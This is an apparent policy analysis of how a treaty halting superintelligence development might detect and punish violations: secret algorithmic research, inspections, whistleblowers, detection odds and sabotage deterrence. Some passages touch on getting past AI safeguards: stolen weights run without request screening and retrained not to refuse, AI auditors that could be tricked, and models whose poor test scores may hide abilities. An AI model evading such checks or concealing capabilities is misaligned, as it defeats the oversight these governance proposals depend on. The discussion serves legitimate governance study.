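### Could research by AI sustain itself on a fixed number of chips?

A hidden project might keep accelerating without any new chips if its AI systems can find methods that make them better at research. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model of this loop. When AI did all the research, progress sustained itself over most of the range of values that the model's creators considered plausible. If people still received a third of the research budget, progress sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations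 naive extrapolations, since they assume that what happens on one chip also happens in frontier laboratories.

Epoch AI's post is more doubtful. If the most important methods yield their gains only in ever larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, then AIs doing research with a fixed stock of chips would run into the same obstacle as human researchers. The post leans against a runaway acceleration, but gives a probability of about 15 per cent to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. Data could be another obstacle, because a model may need examples of every kind of job to be able to do them all. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow the process but not stop it.

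This argument matters to a treaty even while it is unsettled. Suppose that secret research under a treaty would otherwise improve methods by 50 per cent a year, as Rahman assumes, and that help from AI only doubled the pace, so that a project made two years' progress in one. Efficiency would then grow 2.25-fold a year, and the time before a run at 10^22 FLOP could match one at 10^24 would fall from 11.4 years to 5.7.

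### Why permitted inference becomes a threat

Letting declared data centres keep running old models was meant to preserve the benefits of AI, and it was fairly safe while those models could not do useful AI research. Once they can, a halt on training still prevents new models from being trained, but existing models can be used to develop methods that reduce the compute needed to train the next ones.

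Most of the draft's checks, such as slow connections between chips, do little to restrict inference. An inspector can rerun a sample of the work to confirm that the chips answered questions, but would have to read the questions to learn what they were for, which would expose the customers' secrets. The results of the research would also be easy to move. A new training method might fit on a few pages, and a member of a secret project could carry it from a declared data centre to a hidden cluster and test it there.

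Scher and colleagues recognised in 2025 that checking whether somebody is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They mention that AI companies already screen requests for signs that a user wants to make biological weapons, but they don't know how complete this screening is. AI research would probably be harder to recognise, since many of the individual requests would look like ordinary programming or statistics. Companies can also train their models to refuse such requests. Two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks but did the other seven. Neither safeguard would stop someone who had downloaded or stolen the weights, because they could run the model without screening and retrain it not to refuse.

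The date of a treaty therefore matters more than the draft's fixed thresholds suggest. The more capable the models in service when the halt begins, the more research they could do during it, and the less a limit on new training would achieve. A treaty that began in 2027 might have to withdraw the strongest models, allow them only for approved purposes, or limit how much computing anyone could use to run them. The draft already contains a stricter measure, which requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. If that rule covered research by AI, and inspectors had no reliable way to detect such research, it could close most of the data centres that the draft is meant to keep open.

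## Is prohibited development harder to govern than AI research in general?

Only some prohibited development is harder to govern than AI research in general. A small secret team looking for better training methods would be much harder to govern than ordinary AI research, which mostly takes place in the open. A banned training run on thousands of chips would be easier to govern than such a team, because its owner has to obtain, power and house the chips.

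### Why a violator might be harder to reach

Most AI researchers want people to know about their work. They publish papers, apply for grants and work at well-known universities and companies, so a government can influence them through rules on funding and publication. Scher and colleagues suggest that states start with such rules. They expect that making dangerous research socially unacceptable would have a large effect, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Scher estimates informally that making frontier research a crime would cut the total effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

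The people who carried on would be those whom the law deterred least, and they would have strong reasons to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If 1 to 10 per cent of them carried on, that would be 50 to 500 people, not far from the number Scher and colleagues think are critical to frontier development. The comparison is crude, since the lawbreakers might not include the best researchers and would have far fewer chips.

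Limits on publishing research would also slow secret projects. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that trails the leader and advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's. As it catches up, it has less left to learn from the leader, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. A secret project would likewise have to discover better methods alone if open researchers stopped publishing them.

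A ban has less room for error than ordinary regulation. If a few laboratories ignore a rule on reporting their experiments, the regulator still learns most of what the field is doing, but a single undetected project could defeat a ban on superintelligence. This argument is stronger for training a superintelligence than for the research that precedes it, because someone who secretly discovers a better method still has to train a model with it, which gives inspectors another chance to detect the work.

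Violators can also hide among people doing legal work, because the same method may improve both a tumour detector and a general-purpose model. Scher suggests that companies register their research plans in advance. That would prevent some accidental violations and leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses, but Scher concedes that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult.

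Finally, the limits on training and on undeclared clusters have to fall as methods improve. Work that was legal one year could be a violation the next, and inspectors would have to watch more cluster owners.

### Why large training runs are easier to find than ideas

These arguments apply mainly to research. Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past secret weapons programmes were. Chips and data centres are the only part of such research with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few of them.

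An honest state would also find it harder to prove that it is not doing forbidden research than to prove that it is not hiding chips. It can show inspectors that a suspicious building contains no chips, but to show that none of its classified institutes is studying training methods, it might have to let foreigners into all of them. Barnett expects governments unwilling to open military data centres to be just as unwilling to open secret research programmes, whether or not they are breaking the rules.

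Failures to control research are also harder to correct, because inspectors who find a hidden data centre can switch it off but can't make people forget a method. Barnett rates a loss of control over existing chips as difficult to reverse, and continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible.

The activities below run roughly from the easiest to govern to the hardest:

| Activity | Evidence it leaves | Main means of control |
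|---|---|---|
| Open research at universities and companies | Papers, grants, employment records | Rules on funding and publication |
| Banned training on thousands of chips | Chips, electricity use, construction | Chip tracking and inspection |
| Banned research inside a declared company | Code, experiment records, staff | Auditors and code review |
| Banned research by a small secret team | A few people and perhaps a small cluster | Informants and intelligence agencies |

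A team in the last row may eventually need more chips to learn whether its ideas work at scale, which would move it up the table and make it easier to find.

### How the MIRI draft would police research

The treaty's Research Controls division would decide whether Restricted Research is Controlled or Banned and review the Controlled projects that governments monitor. Every party would have a representative in the division, and researchers or companies could ask it to clarify what is legal. In an emergency, the Director-General could move the boundaries immediately, subject to the same thirty-day limit as changes to the training thresholds.

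Article IX requires each state to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the boundary and punishes those who cross it. The agency must also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries, which matters because the draft exempts work on applications, where such discoveries could still occur. For example, if a team working on medical scans accidentally found a way to train any model with half the computing, it would report the method confidentially instead of publishing it, and the agency would pass the report to the Research Controls division.

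Under the draft, each state sets its own penalties, which must be strong enough to deter violations. Scher thinks they could plausibly include prison. A footnote suggests that parties might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. MIRI admits that there is no working definition of Restricted Research. This would be a serious gap in a criminal law, because researchers need to know in advance what could send them to prison.

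The AI Technique Whitelist partly avoids this problem. Training runs above the Monitored Threshold may use only techniques on the list, so inspectors only have to check whether a technique is listed, not judge whether it would advance AI towards superintelligence. If the list began with all the major known methods, an unlisted one would suggest that somebody had done banned research. Scher considers this kind of review especially valuable for keeping secret teams from scaling up their ideas in declared data centres, and thinks software could do much of it without revealing trade secrets.

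MIRI could extend the list to runs below the Monitored Threshold, but students might then need an approved technique for a classroom experiment. The list is also supposed to cover ways of selecting and generating data, where violations are harder to recognise. Inspectors would first have to confirm which data the developer had used, and Scher says the methods for doing so need more research.

Inspectors could also test the finished models. If a model performed much better than expected from its declared methods and computing, its developer might have used a hidden improvement. Scher would treat such a result only as a reason to investigate, because a model's abilities are hard to predict.

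### The people inspectors would watch

How much work this would be depends on whose research matters. Scher and colleagues give figures for several groups:

| Group | Approximate number | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 2,708 contributors named for six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
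| People attending the top AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | 896,000 employees at ten companies |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of AI websites and online courses |

The first figure has the weakest support, because it rests partly on a remark by David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, who said that fewer than 150 people could be trusted "with a giant dollar amount of compute". Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI.

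Suppose inspectors interviewed everyone once a year, and each interviewer could see 200 people in that time. They would need 25 interviewers for the company staff, 350 for the conference attendees and 5,000 for the employees of chip companies. The first two teams would be easily affordable. To reduce the work required for the third group, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the chip companies instead of their employees, since a few rogue engineers could not build a chip factory.

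Watching only the most important people would slow research but not stop it. One member of MIRI's governance team guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate. If the computing needed for a given result now falls threefold every year, it would then fall threefold every three years. Algorithmic progress would take about 12.6 years, instead of 4.2, to close the hundredfold gap between the draft's two main thresholds.

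The draft proposes three ways to check on researchers. In the first, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work or now work close to it. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but Scher thinks even weak signals could help inspectors decide where to look further.

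In the second, inspectors would monitor where these people work. A web version of *Article IX* also covers their "whereabouts". If a dozen leading researchers left their jobs and stopped appearing in public, other governments might suspect a secret project. Barnett thinks there are so few top researchers that it could be hard to recruit them unnoticed. But tracking would fail if the researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate, and a state could avoid it by training younger people whom nobody was watching.

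The third measure would place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as companies that used to develop frontier AI and now only sell products. The United States already stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. An AI company would be harder to inspect, because a banned experiment could look like ordinary software work. Scher therefore suggests that an AI system examine the company's code and experiment records and report only possible violations. Inspectors would need to know that the system had been given all the code and records and that nobody had tricked it.

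Auditors could also leak what they learn. Carlsmith fears that when rival states share sensitive details of their algorithms with an international body, those details will reach the secret projects the body is meant to prevent. Software that reports only violations would reduce this risk, but human auditors who investigated a report might still see the algorithms.

If AI systems do more of the research, watching people will achieve less. Scher suggests screening requests to AI models and letting chips run only approved models. A treaty could also cap computer code at 5 per cent of a new model's training data and require the model to score poorly on tests of AI research. These rules would help only on chips that inspectors can monitor. Developers also lack a reliable way to show that a model cannot do something, so a model that scores poorly might still have abilities that a user could bring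 out later.

### What earlier restrictions achieved

Scientists began keeping nuclear research secret before governments required it. Around 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld several important results from publication because they feared Germany would use them to build an atomic bomb. One result showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes an official history which suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had known the American results.

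This example shows that withholding a single result can matter, but the Germans also made a mistake that nobody could have counted on. The basic science of the bomb was already public. Similarly, AI researchers have already published the transformer and most of the methods for training at scattered sites, so a treaty could restrict only what they discover next.

Since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, US law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen, unless the government releases it. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and there are no widely publicised reports of any other group possessing one. Mark and Scher say that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly to this limited spread. A bomb also requires materials and facilities that are hard to obtain. The closest equivalent in AI is the chip, so this precedent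 better supports combining secrecy with chip controls than relying on secrecy alone.

Paying scientists is a gentler approach. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work and in contact with foreign colleagues. Its success is hard to measure, because nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have sold their skills. A similar programme would probably persuade fewer top AI researchers, because they are often rich, whereas many Soviet scientists needed a salary. Those who believed that superintelligence would benefit everyone might refuse any amount of money.

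Scientists have also restricted their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Scher and colleagues take this as evidence that researchers may accept limits when they are unsure whether they can contain a new threat. But the biologists gave up only particular experiments, while the MIRI draft asks AI researchers to give up the main aim of their field, possibly for decades.

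### Would the rules violate scientific freedom?

In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech would make it harder to ban ideas than training runs. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect AI training algorithms, because people write them and discuss them with one another. They think courts would probably not give a model's weights the same protection, since weights instruct a machine and do not communicate ideas between people.

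A law that classified AI research as secret would be a "prior restraint", which means the government blocks something before it is published. American courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint. Mark and Scher conclude that to classify AI research, the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 2025 they doubted that it could, because nobody had seen AI cause destruction comparable to a nuclear explosion.

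In 1979 the US government won a federal court order under the Atomic Energy Act that stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act's secrecy rules are constitutional.

Licences for training would be easier to defend in court. A licensing system can survive a legal challenge if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal, and if the government must justify each refusal. Courts have also upheld rules on what software does, including limits on exporting a program that simulated nuclear reactions. The draft's numerical thresholds would fit this approach much better than its ban on research that would "significantly" improve AI.

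A broader objection is that banning research deprives everyone of discoveries that nobody can predict. Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that limits on computing alone would fail. They hope to do negligible harm to other fields but accept that the ban might have to be fairly broad within AI. It could therefore harm safety research. Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of slowing AI should be to give people time to study how to make real AI systems safe, but some of that work could also make AI more capable. The Controlled category could permit such work under supervision, at the risk of producing the discoveries that the ban is meant to prevent.

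### Would they give governments too much power?

An agency that tracks researchers' jobs, reads their code and questions them about their ideas could also harass critics of the government. Scher acknowledges that some of the proposed checks could enable political repression or suppress legitimate research. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithmic projects "extremely scary", and much scarier than what controlling computing would require.

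China shows how a state can control its experts without a treaty. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that rules introduced in September 2026 let the government stop citizens from leaving the country if they engage in illegal activities that threaten national or industrial security. Leading AI specialists already needed Beijing's permission to go abroad, even on short private trips. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* reports that their spouses and children now need it too. The government wants to stop technical knowledge from leaving China, but the same controls could be used to enforce a treaty or keep a secret team together.

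Scher and colleagues reply that developing superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. They argue that if somebody built one and could control it, one to ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power. They add that governments already conduct extensive surveillance and restrict nuclear research. They also argue that narrow powers, transparency and oversight by several countries would limit abuse. Carlsmith also suggests having the powers expire after a fixed time unless governments renew them.

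That reply is persuasive if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon, but it does little for a researcher whose own government abuses the system. The draft lets the home state oversee interviews to protect its citizens from foreign officials, but in a repressive country the home state may be the main danger. A treaty could reduce this risk by letting researchers appeal to an independent body and by monitoring machines instead of people where possible. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections. Users of those systems would still lose some privacy, because their requests could reveal as much about them as an interview would.

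## Would a violation be found in time, and what could be done about it?

Finding a violation helps only if other governments still have time to stop it. Their deadline is the breakout time, which runs from a party's decision to break the treaty to its success in building the banned system. Three delays use up that time, so a treaty works only if

time to detect + time to agree on what happened + time to act < breakout time

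Nobody can estimate the breakout time with any confidence, because nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would need. The breakout time would also depend heavily on whether the violator cheated openly or in secret. Suppose a state expelled the inspectors and took over a declared data centre as large as Colossus 2, with almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a month. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take more than twelve years to do as much. Other states would know about the open violation on the first day but might have only weeks to respond. The hidden project would probably leave them more time, but they would have to find it before they could respond.

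Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting data centres keep their chips shortens the breakout time. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The MIRI draft allows both to remain, but it lets the Executive Council cap yearly chip production so that no party accumulates spare capacity. Plan A has a bigger problem of this kind, because it adds computing power while holding AI capabilities down. According to the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), Tom Davidson calls this extra computing power "dry tinder", since a government could quickly redirect it if the deal collapsed.

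### How the chance of detection grows

If a secret project has the same chance p of discovery every month, independent of earlier months, the chance that somebody discovers it within t months is

1 − (1 − p)^t

The monthly chances below are invented, since nobody has measured them for AI projects:

| Chance each month | Within 6 months | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
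| 1% | 6% | 11% | 21% | 45% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 71% | 95% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 92% | 99.8% |

Rahman assumes that a secret training run could last about two years. If the chance of detecting it were 5 per cent each month, it would have a 29 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. If governments needed three months to react, they would have to discover the run in its first 21 months, and would have at most a 66 per cent chance of stopping it.

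In the table, all projects are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half are careless, with a 9 per cent chance of discovery each month, and half are careful, with a 1 per cent chance. The average monthly chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance of discovery within two years drops from 71 to 56 per cent. Of the projects still hidden after two years, 88 per cent are careful. Two years without a discovery should therefore reassure inspectors less than the table suggests.

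Adding more checks helps less if they fail for the same reason. If three checks each miss 30 per cent of violations and fail independently, only 2.7 per cent of violations escape all three. But suppose that one violation in five takes place on a military base, where none of the checks works, and that elsewhere each check independently misses 12.5 per cent. Each check still misses 30 per cent overall, but about 20 per cent of violations now escape all three. A guarded base with hand-picked staff could similarly weaken several of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification at once.

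A more sensitive check would find more violations but also raise more false alarms. Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 sites, two of which hide prohibited work. A test that catches 95 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites would flag about 100 innocent sites and probably both guilty ones. Investigating them all would use up some of the breakout time. Governments that had seen dozens of false alarms might also be slow to react to a real one.

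### What whistleblowers could add

Someone inside a secret project could report it before inspectors suspect anything. Article X of the draft protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with relatives and close associates who helped them or are in danger as a result. It cancels any contract that forbids such reports, requires confidential reporting channels, and obliges parties to offer asylum and safe travel. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such protections, so a whistleblower depends on the laws of the country they are reporting.

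The best evidence on how quickly whistleblowers act comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which drew its cases at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But among cases of continuous wrongdoing with a known end date, the median duration was three years, and a quarter lasted eight years or more. If secret AI projects followed the same pattern, more than half would outlast Rahman's two-year training run.

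The true delays are probably longer, because the sample leaves out wrongdoing that nobody exposed. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation. In a secret state project, that would mean telling the violator, so staff would need to know about an outside channel beforehand.

Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. Nearly three quarters of the cases were American, and people exposing a secret project in a more repressive country could expect worse. But six of the cases came from intelligence work, which suggests that secrecy and careful staff selection do not always keep people quiet.

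Financial rewards might persuade more potential whistleblowers to speak. Beri and Baker recommend giving them a share of any resulting penalty, as American financial regulators already do at rates of 10 to 30 per cent. A treaty violation might not lead to a fine, so governments would need another source of funds. Scher and colleagues also worry that rewards could look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Rewards may matter less here than in finance, since at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers in the sample appeared to have moral reasons, and someone who believed that a project might kill everyone would have a very strong moral reason to report it.

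Intelligence agencies also recruit people inside foreign projects. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that these sources will become more important because AI will flood other channels with noise and disinformation. It adds that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, which would make the sources harder to meet.

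### Who could block an inspection

If a tip or a satellite image pointed to a particular building, any party could request a challenge inspection. The state concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. Until then, other parties could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 1,250 servers, too many to remove in a day, although its staff could erase the data. But sixteen chips fit in two servers, which somebody could drive away in a van before the searches began.

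The main weakness is that an inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. The United States and China, the Council's first two members, could therefore each block an inspection of themselves or an ally. A formal finding that one of them had broken the treaty appears to need the same consensus.

The MIRI draft is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention has the opposite default. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against them, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. The MIRI draft could not copy this rule as it stands, because its council has two members, and excluding one would leave the decision to its rival. A larger council could solve the problem if the United States and China accepted that other countries might outvote them. States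 might not use even a better rule, since none requested a challenge inspection during the chemical convention's first 25 years.

The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory, unless the Council agrees to more. If intelligence had narrowed the search to 100 buildings and only one housed the illegal training, 20 random visits would have a one-in-five chance of finding it. The cap is even less suited to a project spread over dozens of small sites, because visiting 30 of them at the same time, as Rahman advises, would exceed the annual limit.

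Independent intelligence partly makes up for these limits. The United States and China each run their own verification effort, drawing on everything the treaty's technical body learns. If either country vetoed a visit to a suspicious site, the other could keep watching the site, impose sanctions, or act under the draft's provisions on force, which don't require the Council's prior approval. A smaller country that suspected either of them would have much less leverage.

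Inspectors who already work inside a company can ask questions without waiting for a challenge inspection. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes giving such inspectors broad access to staff, hardware and records, and argues that this could make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for declared companies and data centres, but the inspectors would be of little use against an undeclared site.

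### Lessons from nuclear and biological weapons

Governments have argued over the number of inspections before. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate and how much spying it feared, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides could not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

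Daley argues that AI inspectors would face the same conflict in a worse form. Better analysis would let them learn more from each visit about compliance, but also about secrets unrelated to the treaty. If governments limited access to protect those secrets, some doubt about compliance would remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use it to demand more access. The parties to an AI treaty might avoid the conflict as the negotiators did in 1963, by leaving out whatever was hardest to verify, which would probably be research by small teams.

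The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows how long the scale of a violation can stay hidden when a treaty has no inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons but included no means of verification. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the convention and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

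This history weakens the case for relying on the number of participants to expose a project. If each of 10,000 employees had independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of talking to a foreign government each year, the secret would almost certainly have come out in the first year. But the Soviet state could prevent most of its scientists from travelling and punish those who talked, so each scientist's chance of talking was lower than that and was not independent of the others'.

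Inspectors caught North Korea much sooner. In 1992 their measurements contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had produced, and American intelligence pointed to two sites where it might have hidden nuclear waste. The International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision after negotiations, then left in 2003. Other governments had thirteen years' warning but failed to prevent it from testing a nuclear bomb in 2006.

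Efforts to keep Iran from building a bomb went better for longer. An exile group revealed the country's undeclared enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments exposed another, at Fordow, in 2009, before it began operating. Sanctions, sabotage and negotiation followed, then air strikes in 2025, by which time Iran had still not tested a weapon. There was time for all this largely because a country making a bomb has to enrich uranium in big industrial plants, whereas an AI violator with enough chips might need only months.

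### From sanctions to force

The draft's dispute procedure is fast by diplomatic standards. An accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the party to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. But sanctions work slowly. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and the agreement that lifted most of them came nine years later.

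Article XII therefore also permits "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks and seizure of chips to military strikes. Scher and colleagues intend these as a last resort. Except in an emergency, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should come first. Before acting, a state needs credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to start. The action must be proportionate, and the state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The article forbids using such an action to take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each case.

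The least believable part of this arrangement is its treatment of retaliation. The United States is unlikely to accept a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Virginia just because a treaty describes it as protective, and China would be no more likely to accept a strike on Inner Mongolia. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Iran had none, yet it responded with missiles when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025. The review also offers little protection, because the state that acted could veto any finding against itself if it sat on the Council.

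The evidence may also be wrong. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which had obstructed weapons inspectors, as a precedent for enforcement. Five years later the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because their intelligence agencies believed it still had chemical and biological weapons. Searches afterwards found no stockpiles. A government that refused an AI inspection to protect military secrets could arouse similar mistaken suspicion.

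### Deterrence by sabotage

Enforcement would work best if it deterred violations before they happened. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a would-be violator that it would fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens it with severe consequences. MIRI expects leaders who truly feared extinction to accept intrusive inspections and to threaten any country that refused them, a situation it calls "verification at gunpoint". So far, no government has shown that much fear.

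Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to make such a bid. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

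The argument is strongest for a huge data centre, which rivals can locate and which depends on exposed power lines and cooling equipment. It is weaker against a secret project for three reasons. First, rivals have to know that the project exists and who runs it. Second, they have to agree on when it becomes dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project, points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, whereas the only warning of a dangerous AI might be a judgement by experts who often disagree. Third, large training runs already break down every few hours, so a developer might mistake covert sabotage for faulty equipment and carry on.

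Open attacks send a clearer message but risk escalation. They would also do much less damage to a dispersed project. If a state trained a model at 30 equal sites and its rivals destroyed ten, the remaining sites could finish the same run in one and a half times as long, if its training methods tolerated the loss. To stop the run, the attackers would have to find the other 20 sites while the state moved the chips. A threat to bomb large data centres could also encourage states to disperse their chips, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

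### A supervised "shadow" project

Even governments willing to act would have to guess how urgent the danger was. If open AI research stopped for ten years, nobody outside a secret project would know what it could achieve by then. One proposal is for the international authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as they expected a secret one to have. Its progress would suggest how much time was left and how much the treaty's limits needed to be lowered.

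MIRI is undecided about the shadow project. It compares the idea to ordinary security testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, but also to having the good guys "chase a ghost off of a cliff". The project would do the research that the treaty bans. If it succeeded, its methods could leak to the secret projects it was meant to imitate, or the model it trained could be dangerous.

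The shadow project's results would also be hard to interpret. MIRI's guess for the number of unmonitored chips ranges from 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, so the authorities could easily give their project a fiftieth of the computing that a real violator had. If the project made little progress, that might only mean that its researchers were worse than the violator's. A safer version could stop at a fixed level of capability and measure how much computing it needed to get there using known methods. That would give early warning if training began to require less computing, but would not reveal how close anyone was to superintelligence.

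### Would detection settle the political bargain?

Good detection could make governments more willing to stop. Import AI (2026) describes a game-theoretic study of competing AI firms in which stopping becomes self-enforcing once each firm can find out quickly enough that another has continued. The outcome also depends on how much firms trust their rivals to be rational. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop or race. The study is only a rough guide to how states would behave, because states have armies and intelligence agencies that firms lack.

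Plan A's checks would not catch everything, although Astral Codex Ten describes it as a deal that needs no trust. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began hiding chips a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader of the project's post put the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Colossus 2, and the project replied that this figure does not account for later detection. The project's estimate covers only unambiguous evidence, but governments would probably have to decide what to do about weaker evidence long before they had proof.

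*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A doesn't explain how governments would settle disagreements. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI systems to keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until China gives in. Detection works in this case because everyone can see the research, but the outcome depends on who has more power. The critique contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, which has procedures for settling disputes. Throughout the argument, either government could destroy the other's data centres, but it would lose its own. The critique questions whether leaders would accept such a threat without knowing what would happen before it was carried out, especially if one economy depended much more on AI than the other.

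One of the scenario's creators replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. He thought open research and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present race. The critic also doubted that China, which leads in many industries and trails the United States in AI by perhaps eight months, would think it needed such an invasive deal. The scenario's creator conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it were confident of catching up, but added that the United States would then have more.

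The MIRI draft avoids part of this dispute by setting numerical limits that stay in force unless the United States and China agree to change them. Under Plan A, both governments have to keep agreeing on how far to raise the ceiling on capabilities. But the MIRI draft sets no such limit for Restricted Research, so two governments might still disagree about whether an experiment was legal, even if each could see the other's laboratories.

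Neither design would work well if superintelligence came to need very few chips. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader imagined that American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories both learned of an extremely efficient method. Each government could then run it in secret on hardware that the other could not find. Astral Codex Ten accepts that a deal that doesn't depend on trust becomes impossible once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI. The treaty would then hold only if each government feared its own superintelligence enough not to build one, even though it could not check whether the other was building one.
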